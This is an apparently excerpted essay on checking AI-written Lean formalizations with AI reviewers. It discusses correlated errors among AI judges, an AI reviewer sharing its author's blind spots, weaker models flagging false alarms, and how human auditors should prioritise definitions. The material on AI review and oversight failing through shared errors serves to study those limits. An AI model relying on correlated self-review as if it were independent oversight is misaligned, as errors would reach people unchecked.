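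One disagreement between the AI judges and the people was about how to read Lean. In the textbook statement, the map taking x to (x, 1) is an injective homomorphism, which means that it respects multiplication and never sends two different elements to the same place. The Lean statement included only injectivity, because the map's type already guaranteed that it was a homomorphism. Both AI judges gave the Lean statement full marks, while two of the three people rejected it. The AI judges seem right, since Lean would not let anyone give that type to a map that wasn't a homomorphism.

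Feng and colleagues set a harder task with newer models. Each model had to match phrases in a mathematical text with pieces of the Lean version and mark every mismatch, taking account of earlier definitions. Four experts spent about eight person-months preparing the answers. GPT-6 Astra, which was best at finding defects, found every defect in only 34% of the faulty items, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. The scoring is strict, because a model can notice that a statement is wrong and still lose marks for highlighting the wrong phrase. But Astra also did badly when the researchers withheld context needed to settle the meaning, recognising only 28% of these items as undecidable and usually giving a definite verdict on the rest. This weakness is worrying because a reviewer of definitions has to notice when the text leaves a choice open.

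There is less evidence about taste. In the closest test, by Xie and colleagues, Codex approved nearly every pull request. On equal numbers of accepted and rejected versions, it was right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, even though it also had the style-check results and the author's description.

### Why agreement can mislead

If ten reviewers approve a definition, it is tempting to treat this as ten pieces of evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much such a vote is worth. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together, the number of independent judges they are worth is roughly

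n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The errors of the ten judges had a correlation of about 0.21, so together the judges were equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. Three stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

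These judges were choosing the better of two chatbot responses, so the figures may not apply to Lean. Less correlation also doesn't always mean better decisions. Adding weaker models to a panel of three strong ones roughly doubled the independent evidence, but the majority vote of the strong models alone was slightly more accurate (93.3% against 91.5%).

An AI author and an AI reviewer built on the same model have a similar problem. Suppose the author misreads the source in 10% of its definitions. If the reviewer independently misses 10% of those errors, 1% of all the definitions will be wrong and still pass review. If it instead misses 60% of them because it misreads the source in the same way, 6% will. In the diameter example, both might think only of bounded sets and overlook the real line.

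Using a model from another company should help, but perhaps not much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they had the same developer or base architecture. But Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between strong models from different companies as between models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) concludes that mixing model families reduces the correlation but doesn't remove the blind spot.

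Some evidence suggests that review can still be useful when the author and a judge share a model, at least for textbook statements. In one of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, an agent built on GPT-5.2 wrote the statements, and GPT-5.2 was also one of the two judges. A human expert confirmed 67 of the 70 statements that both judges had accepted.

An older model used as the reviewer may instead reject correct statements. When GPT-5.2 graded statements by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it rejected 54 that compiled, but a later review classified only four as real errors. Claude Opus 5.5 took part in that later review, which may have biased the result in favour of its own work. Still, a reviewer much weaker than the author will probably waste people's time with false alarms, and the strongest available reviewer will often be the model that wrote the definition.

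A reviewer also needs to check the code against a source that its author didn't write. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) audited an AI-written project in which 1,834 of the 1,864 informal statements were the AI's own descriptions of its code. As the paper points out, comparing these descriptions with the code mostly tested whether the AI was consistent with itself. The paper also used a better method, in which one model translates the Lean code back into ordinary language without seeing the original statement, so it can't be influenced by what the code is supposed to mean.

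*M2F* (2026) describes a system for formalizing textbooks and papers. The system uses AI reviewers only to sort statements and relies on a human expert to decide whether they are faithful, partly because models can share the same failures. The expert found nothing to correct, which could mean that the statements were good or that the expert was lenient.

One counterexample can show that all the reviewers were wrong about whether a definition is faithful, but errors of taste are harder to correct. Models that have learned from Mathlib may all prefer a real-valued diameter with a junk value, though their agreement would mainly show that they know Mathlib's conventions. The same goes for human reviewers who learned from each other. Two reviewers who always prefer the shorter definition will agree every time, whether or not shorter definitions are better.

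Written rubrics make reviewers more consistent, but a flawed rubric can lead them all to make the same mistakes. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics for other kinds of work gave less essential requirements more weight than more essential ones. But a panel of AI models playing experts decided which requirements were essential, so this finding also depends on AI judgement.

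One way to test reviewers' taste in definitions is to ask them for predictions. A reviewer who prefers the extended diameter might predict that half the theorems in a trial development will no longer need to assume a bounded set. Agents can then write the development with each definition and count the theorems that need the assumption.

### What people should read first

People can't do all this for every definition. Patel and colleagues extracted about 52,000 definitions, theorems and other items from 103 graduate textbooks and traced the concepts behind each one. The longest chain of concepts behind an item had a mean length of 30 and a median of 17. The mean was about 50 in books on Lie algebras or quantum groups and about 6 in books on set theory and logic. An item may depend on more definitions than its longest chain contains, because it can have several chains behind it.

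Small error rates add up when definitions build on one another. If each of 30 definitions has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. For 100 definitions, it is about 37%. Building on a library that people have already checked reduces the risk of error because only the new definitions count toward it.

Some statements need many new definitions. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, depends on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, according to Buzzard's Xena post. The file that states the classification of finite simple groups imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, but only about 5,600 of those lines, the relevant definitions, affect what the theorem means. Software that picks out these definitions saves people about 98% of the reading.

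The expert in Ilin and Nugent's project took a week to review about 5,000 lines. At that rate, one person could audit the statement of the classification in just over a week, though definitions probably take longer to check than proofs. Nobody could read the whole of Tau Ceti that way, so people have to start with the theorems they want to rely on.

Reviewers should first check the definitions behind a theorem for errors that would make it easier to prove, since a finished proof is little protection against those. They should also consider how much depends on each definition. Suppose one definition has 6,000 dependents and a 1% chance of being wrong, and another has 20 dependents and a 30% chance. The expected number of affected declarations is 60 for the first and 6 for the second, so the first deserves attention even though it is probably correct.

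Auditing a random sample of approved definitions would also be sensible. If people read only those that AI reviewers flag, they will never find the errors that all the reviewers miss. If they check 100 randomly chosen definitions and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%.

Ilin and Nugent recommend that experts focus on definitions, theorem statements and the organisation of the whole library, and leave narrow tasks to agents. An agent can check whether it has finished removing an old name, but a good definition also has to suit work that nobody has done yet.

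Checks can establish that both versions of the diameter are correct and count the extra assumptions each requires. Someone still has to decide which version gets the shorter name, whether students should have to learn `ENNReal` so that analysts can leave out an assumption, and which group's theorems the trial should include.
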